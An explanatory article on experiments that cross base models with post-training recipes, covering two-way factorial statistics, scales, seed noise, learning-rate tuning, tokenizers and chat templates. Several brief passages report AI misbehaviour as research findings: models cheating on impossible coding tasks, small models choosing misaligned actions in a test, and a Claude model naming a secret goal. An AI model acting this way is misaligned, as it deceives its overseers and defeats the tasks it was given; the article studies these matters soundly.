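# Crossing base models with post-training recipes: how to run the experiments and what they show about pretraining

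## Base models, post-training recipes and the question the design answers

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. A program produces an answer by repeatedly drawing a token from those probabilities and adding it to the text. Developers first pretrain the model on a very large amount of text, which yields a *base model*. They then post-train the base model into something people can use, such as a chat assistant or a "reasoning" model that writes out long working before it answers. The *post-training recipe* is the data, training objective, settings and order of stages used in post-training.

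A research group can run one post-training recipe on several base models, or several recipes on one base model, and compare the resulting models. Crossing bases with recipes like this is a fairly direct way to find out how much of a model's behaviour depends on pretraining and how much on post-training.

### The stages of training

Most developers publish little about their training data. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI is an exception. Its paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of one model family.

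During pretraining, the model practises predicting the next token of ordinary documents. For Olmo 3, these came to about 5.9 trillion tokens, from sources including web pages, academic PDFs and code repositories. Predicting well takes knowledge and some reasoning. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a page that asks for 347 × 28 and begins a worked solution, which a model can only continue correctly if it has the procedure for long multiplication. But a base model doesn't respond to prompts in a consistent way. Given a question, it may answer, or it may continue with more questions, as in an exam paper.

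Mid-training continues next-token training on a smaller, more carefully selected body of text. Olmo 3's mid-training used 100 billion tokens, with a large share of mathematics, code, question answering and instructions. The term has no standard definition, as *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) points out, but *OctoThinker* (2025) lists preparation for post-training among the aims of mid-training. Ettinger and colleagues included instructions and written-out reasoning for that purpose. Researchers usually count mid-training as part of making the base model, so a current "base model" has often already been trained on many examples of an assistant following a user's instructions.

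Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example responses to prompts. After this stage, the model answers prompts by default, in the style of the examples. *Tülu 3*, by Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), uses about 940,000 prompts for SFT, with responses from people or from strong models such as GPT-4o. The next stage, preference optimization, uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one marked as better. The usual algorithm, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. In the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts problems whose results can be checked, with no example answers to imitate. A program rewards the correct attempts, and training makes attempts like those more probable.

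Later stages of a recipe can raise a model's scores on some tests while lowering them on others. Lambert and colleagues post-trained Meta's Llama 3.1 base model with 8 billion parameters. Its score on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, rose from 31.5 after SFT to 42.0 after DPO and 43.7 after RLVR, while its average on six safety tests fell from 93.1 to 87.2 to 85.5.

Pretraining no longer always takes most of the computing, so we can't assume on that basis that it matters most. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, base training took about 47 days and post-training about 9. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, describes a model whose reinforcement learning used more machine time than its pretraining. Pretraining on 23.8 trillion tokens took under four weeks on 6,144 GPUs, and reinforcement learning then took four weeks on about 10,500 GPUs of the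 same type.

### Where a behaviour comes from

When an assistant refuses to help with a poison, reasons through a proof, or shows a political bias, inspecting the finished model rarely reveals whether the behaviour came from pretraining or post-training. For example, Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. Reflection had filtered harmful text out of the pretraining data, fine-tuned on examples of reasoning about safety, run reinforcement learning on jailbreaks and long conversations, and merged several specialist models into one. Any of these steps might account for much of the 88.9%.

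The answer bears on a dispute in AI safety over whether language models are broadly aligned *by default*, meaning that they tend to do what people want without their developers having to do anything exceptional. Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Alignment will happen by default*, argues that models learn what is good and bad from pretraining, and that later training quickly pushes them towards the good. Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* argues more cautiously that human writing is full of norms, so a model that predicts it well absorbs a "normative prior", and post-training selects within that prior. The opposing view is that pretraining supplies only raw capability, and that refusals and honesty come from post-training.

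Some commenters on Garriga-Alonso's essay reject its premise that today's assistants behave well, citing models that invent quotations or cheat on impossible coding tasks. Even readers who accept the premise still need to know where the good behavior comes from. If it comes from pretraining on human text, it should survive a careless post-training recipe and appear in most laboratories' models. If the recipe creates it, it is only as dependable as the recipe, and anyone who downloads a base model can train an assistant without it.

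The Cosmos essay predicts that some gains in alignment should arrive "for free" with richer pretraining, whereas if alignment came only from post-training, gains should track the effort developers put into post-training. An experiment could test this. The essay's example is the improvement from Claude 3 Sonnet to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but outsiders cannot use it to decide between these explanations because they do not know what Anthropic changed at each stage.

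### Why two finished products cannot settle it

The same problem affects any comparison between different companies' models. Lambert and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's own assistant, and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Llama scored 42.5 on MATH and Qwen scored 69.9. The two companies used different bases and different recipes, so the 27-point gap could be due to Qwen's base, Alibaba's recipe, or both.

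When Lambert and colleagues fine-tuned both bases on their own SFT data, Llama scored 31.5 on MATH and Qwen 49.4. The recipe was the same, so the 18-point gap shows that the bases differ in something that matters for MATH. But the gap was measured with only one SFT mix, and Meta's or Alibaba's recipe might have widened or closed it, so we can't attribute 18 of the 27 points to the base and the other 9 to the recipe. The gap also depends on the test. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the same two models were only 3 points apart.

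Equal scores are just as hard to interpret. The two companies' assistants scored 75.2 and 75.0 on safety, but a cautious base with a weak recipe could score the same as a less cautious base with a strong one. Lambert and colleagues' finished model, which shares its base with Meta's assistant, scored 85.5, so the recipe clearly affects the score on that base. In a separate test, they removed the safety examples from their SFT data. The safety score after SFT fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while the MATH score barely changed. The remaining 74.7 could come from pretraining, which would support alignment by default, but it could just as well come from the rest of the SFT data, much of which consists of answers by models such as GPT-4o that had safety training of their own.

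### Three designs

The options form a grid in which each row is a base model, each column is a post-training recipe, and each cell is the model you get by applying that recipe to that base model.

| | Recipe 1 | Recipe 2 | Recipe 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Base A** | A1 | A2 | A3 |
| **Base B** | B1 | B2 | B3 |
| **Base C** | C1 | C2 | C3 |

Comparing Llama Instruct with Qwen Instruct amounts to comparing A1 with B2.

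Running *one recipe on many bases* fills a column (A1, B1, C1). If the results differ by more than chance, the base matters under that recipe. For example, Reflection gave the same safety training to a model with 100 billion parameters and one with 501 billion, and found 48.7% fewer wrongful refusals in the larger model. A column cannot show whether a second recipe would rank the bases the same way. It also cannot show which feature of the base caused the difference, since Llama and Qwen differ in data, tokenizer, architecture and much else. Ettinger and colleagues complain that the leading open work on RLVR started from models with undisclosed pretraining data, so nobody could rule out leaked test questions as the cause of a gain.

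In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) avoid the second difficulty by pretraining their own base models. The four models have 6.9 billion parameters each and differ only in what their training text contains about AI systems. The researchers then gave all four identical SFT and DPO. In the test, each model read a description of a situation and chose between an aligned and a misaligned action. After post-training, and with a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose pretraining included extra stories of well-behaved AI. This is good evidence that differences in pretraining can still affect behaviour after post-training, at least for small models and multiple-choice questions.

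Running *many recipes on one base* fills a row (A1, A2, A3) and shows how far post-training can move a behaviour from a given starting point. Lambert and colleagues' results include such a row for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base. On safety, Meta's recipe scored 76.5, the Hermes 3 recipe from Nous Research 57.9, and Tülu 3 88.3, a range of about 30 points among models with the same pretraining. A row covers only one base, and the recipe that scores best on Llama may not do so on Qwen.

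The *full grid* fills every cell and is the only one of the three designs that can show whether a recipe's effect changes from base to base. It takes a lot of compute, since nine cells require nine runs even with only one run per cell. One run per cell is also weak evidence, because scores vary with the random seed. When Lambert and colleagues changed only the seed, the average score of their 70-billion-parameter SFT model ranged from 70.0 to 72.6.

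Even a full grid can attribute only differences between models to the base or the recipe, so it can't show the source of a behaviour they all share. Every base in a typical grid was pretrained on web text. If all nine models are polite, the grid shows no effect of the base, even though pretraining on human text may have made them all polite. Likewise, if a recipe adds 20 points on every base, the grid can't show whether it taught them something new or drew out something they already had.

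### What the grid might show

If the recipe dominates, models in the same column, which share a recipe, should behave much alike, and models in the same row, which share a base, should differ. If the base dominates, its strengths and flaws should persist whatever the recipe, so the models in a row should behave much alike and those in a column should differ.

The elicitation view differs from the second of these, though the two are often confused. It holds that post-training extracts and amplifies behaviour that the base can already produce. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay by Nathan Lambert of the Tülu 3 team, compares the base to the chassis and engine that a Formula 1 team starts the year with. The team makes most of its gains in speed during the season, by working on aerodynamics and systems. Lambert therefore expects recipes to make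 a large difference on a fixed base, while the base determines what they can extract. Lambert also rejects the stronger "Superficial Alignment Hypothesis", which holds that post-training teaches little beyond style and format.

Lambert's evidence is suggestive but rather loose. Reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems can beat supervised training on millions of mathematics examples, which would be odd if post-training had to teach the subject from nothing. However, Lambert does not name a common base model for the two cases. He also notes that the average score of the institute's OLMoE assistant rose from 35 to 48 between versions, with most of pretraining unchanged. Lambert counts mid-training as post-training. If it were counted as part of the base instead, some of the 13-point gain would have to be attributed to a better base.

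*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) provides a cleaner result. It examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen mathematics model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right after it. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 tries at each. However, the problems were easy and the base model had specialised mathematical pretraining. The paper also found modest real gains from longer training.

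Marks and colleagues extend the elicitation view from ability to character. They suggest that a base model can simulate many personas, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. When they started a Claude model's private reasoning with words about a secret goal, it went on to name paperclips, the stock example from stories of AI takeover. They think it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this. They are unsure how complete their account is.

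Opponents reply that post-training can create abilities. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues this for RLVR, because practice on solvable sub-tasks can build chains of reasoning that the base model lacked. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) takes a middle position, arguing that reinforcement learning can help create an ability, but only when something else, such as search, interaction or new information, makes previously unreachable answers reachable.

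A third possibility, besides either step dominating, is that a recipe's effect depends on the base model it is applied to. Statisticians call this an interaction, and there is a hint of one in the four models of Tice and colleagues. Before post-training, the model trained on extra text about misbehaving AI made misaligned choices more often than the ordinary model (51% versus 45%), but after identical post-training it did better than the ordinary one.

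*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) argues that whether reinforcement learning teaches or amplifies depends on the state of the base model. According to the paper, what matters is how often the base already produces a complete correct solution and whether it can carry out the component skills one at a time. If the base does both well, reinforcement learning amplifies. If it has the skills but rarely produces complete solutions, it has to learn to combine them. If it also lacks the skills, it needs other training first. In Qu's experiments with small models on synthetic tasks, some checkpoints performed every component reliably but gained nothing from reinforcement learning, because they never sampled a complete solution that could earn a reward. After a modest amount of supervised practice at combining the skills, the same reinforcement learning worked. A recipe's failure on a base is therefore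 weak evidence that pretraining didn't teach the skills.

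## Planning the grid and calculating the interaction

To measure how much a recipe's effect changes from base to base, researchers can use the standard statistical model for a table with two factors. Huang, in *8.1-8.6 Two-Way Factorial Designs*, explains it with experiments on barley seeds and cheese. With bases as the rows and recipes as the columns, the model is:

yᵢⱼ = μ + αᵢ + βⱼ + (αβ)ᵢⱼ + ε

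- yᵢⱼ is the score of one run of recipe j on base i.
- μ is the average over all the cells of the grid.
- αᵢ is the main effect of base i, meaning how far its average over all the recipes lies above or below μ.
- βⱼ is the main effect of recipe j, meaning how far its average over all the bases lies above or below μ.
- (αβ)ᵢⱼ is the interaction term for the cell. Despite the notation, it is a single number and not a product of α and β. It is whatever remains of the cell's true average after adding up μ, αᵢ and βⱼ.
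- ε is noise, the amount by which this run differs from the average of many runs that differ only in their seeds.

If every interaction term is zero, switching from one recipe to another changes the score by the same number of points on every base.

When every cell has the same number of runs, you can calculate all the terms from averages. Each cell mean is the average result across that cell's seeds. Then αᵢ is the row mean minus the overall mean, βⱼ is the column mean minus the overall mean, and (αβ)ᵢⱼ is the cell mean minus its row mean minus its column mean plus the overall mean.

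### A worked example

These invented scores are percentages of test questions answered correctly.

| | Recipe 1 | Recipe 2 | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Base A** | 95 | 90 | 92.5 |
| **Base B** | 60 | 50 | 55 |
| **Column mean** | 77.5 | 70 | 73.75 |

The base effect is the difference between the row means, 37.5 points, so α is +18.75 for base A and −18.75 for base B. The recipe effect is the difference between the column means, 7.5 points, so β is +3.75 for recipe 1 and −3.75 for recipe 2. For cell A1, adding the main effects to the grand mean gives 73.75 + 18.75 + 3.75 = 96.25. The actual score is 95, so the interaction term is −1.25. The same calculation gives +1.25 for A2 and B1, and −1.25 for B2.

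The interaction is usually easier to think of as a difference of differences. Recipe 1 beats recipe 2 by 5 points on base A and by 10 points on base B, so the interaction is 5 − 10 = −5 points. Comparing the bases first gives the same answer, since A leads B by 35 points under recipe 1 and by 40 under recipe 2, and 35 − 40 = −5. The course notes *2^2 Factorial Designs* (2021) instead define the interaction as half of this difference, which would be −2.5 here, so figures from two papers are directly comparable only if both use the same definition.

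An interaction also changes how we should read the main effects. The recipe effect of 7.5 points is the average of 5 and 10, so it isn't the effect on either base. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, give a more extreme example. They cite a study in which heavy coffee drinkers had about a third of the usual risk of Parkinson's disease if they were men, and no lower risk if they were women, and they consider an average over both sexes meaningless.

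### Why the sign changes near a ceiling

In points, recipe 1 has a bigger advantage over recipe 2 on the weaker base, B. But base A already scores 90 under recipe 2, so no recipe could beat that by more than 10 points. As a proportion of errors, recipe 1's advantage is bigger on base A, where it makes half as many errors as recipe 2 (5% against 10%), than on base B, where it makes four fifths as many (40% against 50%).

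A common way to allow for this is to convert each score p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Base A's scores become 2.94 and 2.20, a difference of 0.75. Base B's become 0.41 and 0, a difference of 0.41. The interaction is now about +0.34, so recipe 1 has a bigger advantage on the *stronger* base.

The sign changes because assuming no interaction predicts a different score for base A on each scale. Recipe 1 adds 10 points to base B's score, and adding 10 points to base A's score would bring it to 100. The recipe adds 0.41 to base B's log-odds, and adding 0.41 to base A's log-odds would bring its score only to 93.1. Base A's score with the recipe is 95, which is below the first prediction and above the second. The sign would also change for any other score between 93.1 and 100.

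A fixed step in log-odds therefore changes a score by fewer points near 0 or 100 than near 50. *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026), a paper on a statistical model of social networks, calls an interaction "mechanical" if it comes only from this effect. In a grid, a strong base and a weak base can show a mechanical interaction in points even if the recipe shifts both by the same amount in log-odds.

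Other transformations can remove interactions too. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) simulates data in which two variables have a significant interaction that disappears when the outcome is replaced by its logarithm. Berrington de González and Cox call such interactions removable. They note that no transformation can remove a reversal, where a treatment helps one group on average and harms another. If recipe 1 wins on base A and loses on base B, it does so in points, log-odds and any other scale that keeps the scores in order. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) reports such a reversal between smaller and larger models. Reversals are therefore the safest evidence of an interaction, but requiring one would mean ignoring many real differences in the size of an effect.

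### Raw scores, gains or log-odds

The choice of scale depends on the question. Berrington de González and Cox discuss a study of lung cancer in which smoking multiplied the risk by 21.7, asbestos by 10.2, and both together by 43.1. The joint figure would be 221 if the risks multiplied and 31 if the extra risks added, and the data were consistent with the additive figure. The researchers wanted to know whether asbestos workers needed special help to stop smoking. That depends on the number of extra cancers, so the additive scale was the relevant one.

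Raw scores suit practical questions, such as which recipe will get more of a user's questions right on a given base. Log-odds are better when the bases start at very different levels and we want to know whether pretraining changed how well the recipe works. More generally, *The Differential Geometry of Homogeneity Spaces Across Effect Scales* (2015) argues that an effect that is stable across groups is more likely to carry over to new ones, and that differences in probability tend to be less stable than odds ratios.

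However, using log-odds assumes a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 100. On a four-option test, guessing scores 25, and if 3% of the answer key is wrong, a perfect model scores about 97. Log-odds are also undefined for a score of exactly 0 or 100.

A gain is a base's score after post-training minus its score before. Gains show what a recipe added, and Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) use them to compare ten bases in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*. Gains don't solve the ceiling problem, and they don't change the interaction between two recipes, because the same baseline is subtracted from both cells in a row and cancels. But they can reverse the base effect. Suppose A and B scored 85 and 20 before post-training. Their average gains would be 7.5 and 35, so B, the weaker base, would lead by 27.5 points, while the interaction would still be −5.

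The meaning of a gain also depends on the baseline. Li started from Qwen 2.5 models that Alibaba had already instruction-tuned. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% on GSM8K when the scoring program required a fixed answer format and 62.9% when it accepted other formats. Under the strict rule, a recipe could gain 50 points on this model by teaching it only the format.

If the sign of the interaction depends on the scale, as in the invented example, a paper should report this along with the cell scores. In that case, "Recipe 1 works better on weaker bases" is too strong a conclusion.

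### Noise between runs

If each cell has n seeds and its scores have standard deviation s across seeds, the cell's mean has variance s²/n. The interaction adds and subtracts four independent cell means, so its variance is 4s²/n and its standard error is 2s/√n. With s = 2 points and n = 3, the standard error is about 2.3 points.

Twelve runs would not establish the interaction in the example, either in points or in log-odds. The −5 points would be 2.2 standard errors from zero, but because researchers also have to estimate s from the same 12 runs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −10.3 to +0.3. The evidence in log-odds is weaker still, because near the ceiling a small change in points is a large change in log-odds. If s is 2 points in every cell, the +0.34 has a standard error of about 0.28.

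Estimating the interaction as precisely as the recipe effect takes four times as many seeds, because the standard error of the recipe effect in the same grid is s/√n, half that of the interaction. With s = 2, detecting a 5-point interaction 80% of the time takes about six seeds per cell (24 runs), and detecting a 2-point interaction at the same rate takes about 32 seeds per cell (128 runs).

These numbers depend heavily on s, which varies widely between experiments. For six training methods on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Li found standard deviations between 0.2 and 1.8 points on GSM8K. On the 3-billion-parameter model, two DPO runs scored 16.45 and 12.43. Li reports a standard deviation of 2.01 for this pair, but the usual estimate, which divides by n − 1, is 2.8. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports standard deviations of only 0.3 to 0.5 points over three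 seeds. If s were 0.4, three seeds per cell would give a standard error of 0.5 points. It is therefore worth running a few seeds on each base before choosing n.

Li also says that five seeds give 80% power to detect a 1-point difference between two methods. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the detectable difference would be closer to 4 points.

Researchers should also check that changing the seed changes the training run. In Li's first runs, a PyTorch component ordered the data without using the seed, and DPO scored exactly 51.18% three times. After Li fixed the bug, three new runs averaged 49.08%. The original runs would have given a standard error of zero for a score about 2 points too high.

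One run per cell is not enough to separate a general interaction from noise, as MathWorld's *Two-Way ANOVA* notes. *DEPART* (2026), which compares seven models on many benchmarks and languages, leaves out its highest-order interaction for this reason. An interaction left out of the analysis becomes part of the residual, where a reader can easily mistake it for noise.

### Why many questions do not make up for few bases

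Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, trained two bases on two instruction datasets, with three seeds per cell. They tested the models on cognitive biases such as anchoring, using about 30,000 test cases. With that many cases we can measure each of the 12 models precisely, but we can't learn how a third base would respond to the same datasets. Itzhak and colleagues list the small number of bases as a limitation, and they checked their result on public fine-tunes of two more bases.

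For a claim about bases in general, the sample size is the number of bases. Let τ be the standard deviation, from base to base, of one recipe's true advantage over another. With B independent bases and n seeds per cell, the average advantage has a standard error of √((τ² + 2s²/n)/B). Suppose that τ is 5 points and s is 2. Sixteen runs on two bases, with four seeds per cell, give a standard error of 3.7 points. Sixteen runs on eight bases, with one seed per cell, give 2.0. With only two bases, even unlimited seeds and test questions would leave it at 3.5. (The eight-base design has its own cost, since one seed per cell says little about any particular base.)

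Psychologists have the same problem with people and test items. *Published estimates of group differences in multisensory integration are inflated* calculates how many participants a study needs to detect a 10% difference between two populations with 80% power. The number falls from 450 with one stimulus to 300 with two, but only to 205 with sixteen.

Two models from one family don't count as two independent bases. When Harada and colleagues fine-tuned their ten bases on ten datasets, the gains were highly correlated within families. Three of the ten bases descended from Llama 3 and two from Mistral, so the grid had only seven separate lineages. If k results have an average correlation of r, they carry about as much information as k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies this formula to nine language models acting as judges, whose errors had an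 average correlation of 0.39, and finds the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. By the same formula, two bases from one family whose responses to a recipe correlate at 0.8 are equivalent to about 1.1 independent bases.

Choosing bases from different companies helps, but perhaps less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, against 13% expected by chance. Sharing a company or an architecture raised agreement by about 7 or 8 points each. Models' responses to a recipe might be less alike than their wrong answers. Some models are also related in ways that were never announced. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) compares models' weights and confirms that Miqu-70B, from the French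 company Mistral, is not independent of Meta's Llama 2 70B.

### When to treat bases as a random factor

Statisticians call a factor *fixed* if the conclusions concern only the levels in the experiment, and *random* if those levels represent a wider population. Treating bases as random adds the variation between bases, τ, to the uncertainty about a recipe's average effect.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats test items as random but models as fixed, because researchers usually choose models on purpose and don't want to generalise to a population of them. *The generalizability crisis* argues that psychologists often do want to generalise but use fixed factors anyway, which can greatly inflate false positives. Base models can be treated as fixed if the claim is only that a recipe works better on Qwen 2.5 than on Llama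 3.1, but they need to be treated as random if the claim is that the recipe improves language models in general.

With only a few bases, the estimate of τ is very poor. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) treats its six models as random in a secondary analysis, and describes its estimate of the variance between them as very imprecise. If six independent bases suggest a τ of 5 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 12 points, assuming a normal distribution. For clinical trials run at several centres, which are rarely a random sample of anything, Berrington de González and Cox recommend first looking for features of the centres that explain the differences. If that fails and there are only a few centres, they think it wiser to report each centre's results separately than to rely on a fragile estimate of the variance. The same advice suits most grids of base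 models.

With many base models, the analysis can include a term for the model family as well as one for the individual base. *Computational Typology* (2025) does this for human languages, which are also grouped into families.

### Shares of variance depend on the bases chosen

Papers often summarise a grid by saying that the base "explains" some percentage of the variance. To calculate this share, we square the base effect α for each cell and add up the squares over all the cells. We do the same for the recipe effects and the interaction terms, then divide each sum by the total of all three. In the invented example, the sums are 1,406.25 for the base, 56.25 for the recipe and 6.25 for the interaction, so the base accounts for 95.7% of the variance, ignoring noise.

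The grid could also include a much weaker base C, which scores 17.5 under recipe 1 and 10 under recipe 2. Alternatively, base B could give way to base D, which scores 92 and 82, nearly as high as base A.

| Bases in the grid | Recipe effect | Base share | Recipe share | Interaction share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 7.5 points | 95.7% | 3.8% | 0.4% |
| A, B and C | 7.5 points | 98.6% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
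| A and D | 7.5 points | 32.6% | 60.6% | 6.7% |

The recipe effect is 7.5 points in all three grids. Adding base C cuts the recipe's share by about two thirds, and swapping B for D makes the recipe look more important than the base. A wider range of recipes would likewise raise the recipe's share. So a statement such as "pretraining explains 96% of the behaviour" applies only to the bases and recipes tested, and two studies can report different percentages even when the effects they measure are consistent.

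Li's "hierarchy of leverage" has this weakness. It attributes about 50 points to model scale and about 1 to the choice of loss function, but the models ranged from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Models of 7 and 14 billion might have differed much less. *How Seemingly Inconsequential Design Choices Dictate Performance of LLMs in Pathology* (2026) uses variance shares more cautiously, only to rank its factors and not to test them, because its runs are not independent. But even a ranking can change with the levels chosen, as bases A and D show. Effects are easier to compare across studies when they are reported in points or log-odds, with the range of bases stated.

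### What to fix before training

Researchers should choose the base models first. If the hypothesis concerns a feature of pretraining, such as extra mathematics, they should include at least two unrelated model families that have the feature and two that lack it. With only one family on each side, any other difference between the families could explain the result. Researchers should also specify each recipe fully, including the chat template and how they will tune settings on each base. Before post-training, they should run the tests on every base with the same prompts and scoring program.

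Researchers can work out the number of seeds from a trial estimate of s and the smallest interaction that would matter. Choosing a main test on which the strongest base will score well below the ceiling avoids much of the trouble with scales. They should still choose between points and log-odds in advance, because that choice can determine the sign of the interaction.

Finally, they should name the contrast they will test. A grid of three bases and three recipes contains nine different two-by-two tables, and the largest of nine noisy interactions will often look impressive. An overall test of all the interaction terms avoids singling out the largest, but Berrington de González and Cox warn that in a large table it is poor at detecting any specific pattern. A single prediction is easier to test, for example that recipe 1's advantage over recipe 2, in log-odds on MATH, is larger on the bases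 with extra mathematics. Researchers who want to test several contrasts can set a stricter threshold for each. Li compared 19 variants with ordinary DPO and required a p-value below 0.05/19, or 0.0026. The best variant was 4.1 points ahead with a p-value of 0.013, which missed that threshold but would have been significant at 0.05 if it had been the only comparison.

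## Keeping the recipe the same on bases that differ

Each column of a grid is supposed to hold one recipe, but "the same recipe" can mean two things. Researchers can run identical settings on every base, including learning rate, batch size and number of steps, or they can spend equal effort tuning the settings for each base and compare the best results. The two approaches can produce different interactions between base and recipe, even with the same bases and data.

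### Identical settings or equal tuning

The learning rate usually causes the problems. At each training step, the optimiser changes the weights θ by −ηg, where g is the gradient of the loss and η is the learning rate. The steps overshoot if η is too large, and the model learns little in the time available if η is too small. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) cites the classical result that the best rate is roughly proportional to 1/λ, where λ measures how sharply the loss curves in its steepest direction. Two base models start from different weights, where the curvature generally differs, so there is no reason to expect one rate to suit both.

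Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a substitute for full fine-tuning, which changes every weight. LoRA freezes each weight matrix W and learns a correction (α/r)BA, where A and B are thin matrices of rank r and α is a scaling constant. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r = 16, it trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Researchers have published many supposedly better variants. Lee and colleagues compared nine of them with plain LoRA on four pretrained models and found that the best learning rates could differ tenfold between methods. When each method used its own best rate, all ten finished within 1–2% of each other. Of the 64 earlier papers they surveyed, 46 had used a fixed rate, so some of the published advantages probably came from a rate that happened to suit the new method.

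Reusing a learning rate across bases can create a false interaction between base and recipe, or hide a real one. Suppose that LoRA scores 2 points below full fine-tuning on both base A and base B when every combination is well tuned, so there is no interaction. If researchers choose LoRA's learning rate on A and reuse it on B, where it is too high and lowers LoRA's score by 3 points, the deficit will be 2 points on A and 5 on B. B's pretraining will then appear to have made it less suited to LoRA. Now suppose the true deficits are 2 points on A and 5 on B. If the shared rate suits B but lowers LoRA's score on A by 3 points, the measured deficit will be 5 points on both.

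These performance losses are realistic. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) fine-tuned models to classify unsafe prompts, with learning rates fixed in advance. On one of its models, the fixed rates were four times too high for both LoRA and full fine-tuning. This lowered LoRA's score by 3.4 points and full fine-tuning's by only 0.2, so comparing the methods at the fixed rates overstates the advantage of full fine-tuning by about 3 points. Tuning the rate for each method doesn't always remove the difference, though. In *LoRA's Second Descent Extends Beyond Parameter Parity* (2026), which trained small vision models, it only narrowed LoRA's deficit.

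Even with equal tuning, reporting only the best score hides that a base is harder to train if it responds to a recipe only within a narrow range of learning rates. Picking the best score also rewards luck. If five settings are equally good and a researcher tries each once, the highest score will be about 1.2 standard deviations above their true average, so the cells with the noisiest runs gain the most. The remedy is to choose the setting on separate validation questions and then rerun it with new seeds.

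For a claim about pretraining, tuning the recipe equally on every base is usually better than using identical settings. The recipe's published settings were chosen on a particular base, so a failure on another base may only show that the settings don't transfer. Identical settings are useful for the narrower question of what happens when someone runs the published script on a different model. A researcher with enough compute should plot the score against the learning rate for every pair of base and recipe, which gives both comparisons. With three bases, three recipes and five learning rates, that takes 45 runs at one seed each. The range of rates should be wide enough that the best one is never at the edge.

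Tuning won't fix the differences below, which an experimenter meets in roughly this order.

### The tokenizer

Researchers rarely replace the tokenizer that comes with a base model, so the same training text becomes a different sequence of tokens on each base. For example, Llama 3's tokenizer puts up to three digits in one token, while Qwen 2.5's gives every digit its own token, so a worked calculation takes more tokens on Qwen. If the recipe cuts examples off at a fixed number of tokens, it cuts off more of them on one base than on another. If it fills each batch up to a fixed number of tokens, the number of examples per step differs between bases.

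The special tokens that chat recipes use to mark where a turn begins and ends can cause a worse problem. If these tokens weren't in a base's pretraining data, the base has no useful internal representation of them, and LoRA usually leaves the weights that hold those representations frozen. The typical symptom is that the model answers correctly and then keeps writing, because it never learned to produce the end token. Full fine-tuning of the same base may avoid the problem, and the difference would then look like an interaction between the base and the training method.

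Researchers can check this in minutes by running the whole training set through each tokenizer, counting the tokens per example and the share of examples cut short, and confirming that each marker becomes a single token. When comparing loss across bases, they should use loss per byte of text rather than loss per token, because different tokenizers split the same text into different tokens.

### The chat template and system prompt

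A chat template wraps a question in the markers that separate turns. Some templates also insert a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation. If the user supplies no system prompt, the template for Qwen2.5-Math, a family of Qwen models with extra mathematical pretraining, inserts one that asks the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box, using the LaTeX command that draws a frame around an expression. Qwen2.5-Math and Llama can therefore receive different prompts even when a researcher sends both the same bare question, which is easy to miss. According to *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), this happened in the code of an earlier evaluation paper that specified no system prompt.

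Shao and colleagues also measured how much the prompt matters. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a 500-question subset of the MATH benchmark, with five prompts and no training in between.

| Prompt | MATH-500 score | Answers the scoring program could read |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4 | 78.9% |
| The words "Math Problem:" before the question | 55.8 | 72.1% |
| From an evaluation paper | 61.6 | 93.1% |
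| From SimpleRL-Zoo, an RLVR project | 63.2 | 85.4% |
| Irrelevant placeholder text | 68.8 | 84.1% |

The best prompt, a paragraph of "Lorem ipsum" (the mock Latin typesetters use as filler), raised the score by 19.4 points over the default. Better formatting doesn't explain much of this gain, since the share of readable answers rose by only about 5 points, and the "Math Problem:" prompt beat the default with fewer readable answers.

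This makes any gain measured from the default prompt hard to interpret. With the default prompt, RLVR with correct rewards raised the same model's score by 29.1 points, to 78.5. Measured from the placeholder prompt's score, the gain would be 9.7 points. RLVR with random rewards raised the score by 21.4 points, to 70.8, only 2 points above the untrained model's score with the placeholder prompt. When Shao and colleagues repeated the training with different prompts, the runs using the first, second and fourth prompts in the table ended at similar scores, so the size of the gain depended largely on how low the model started.

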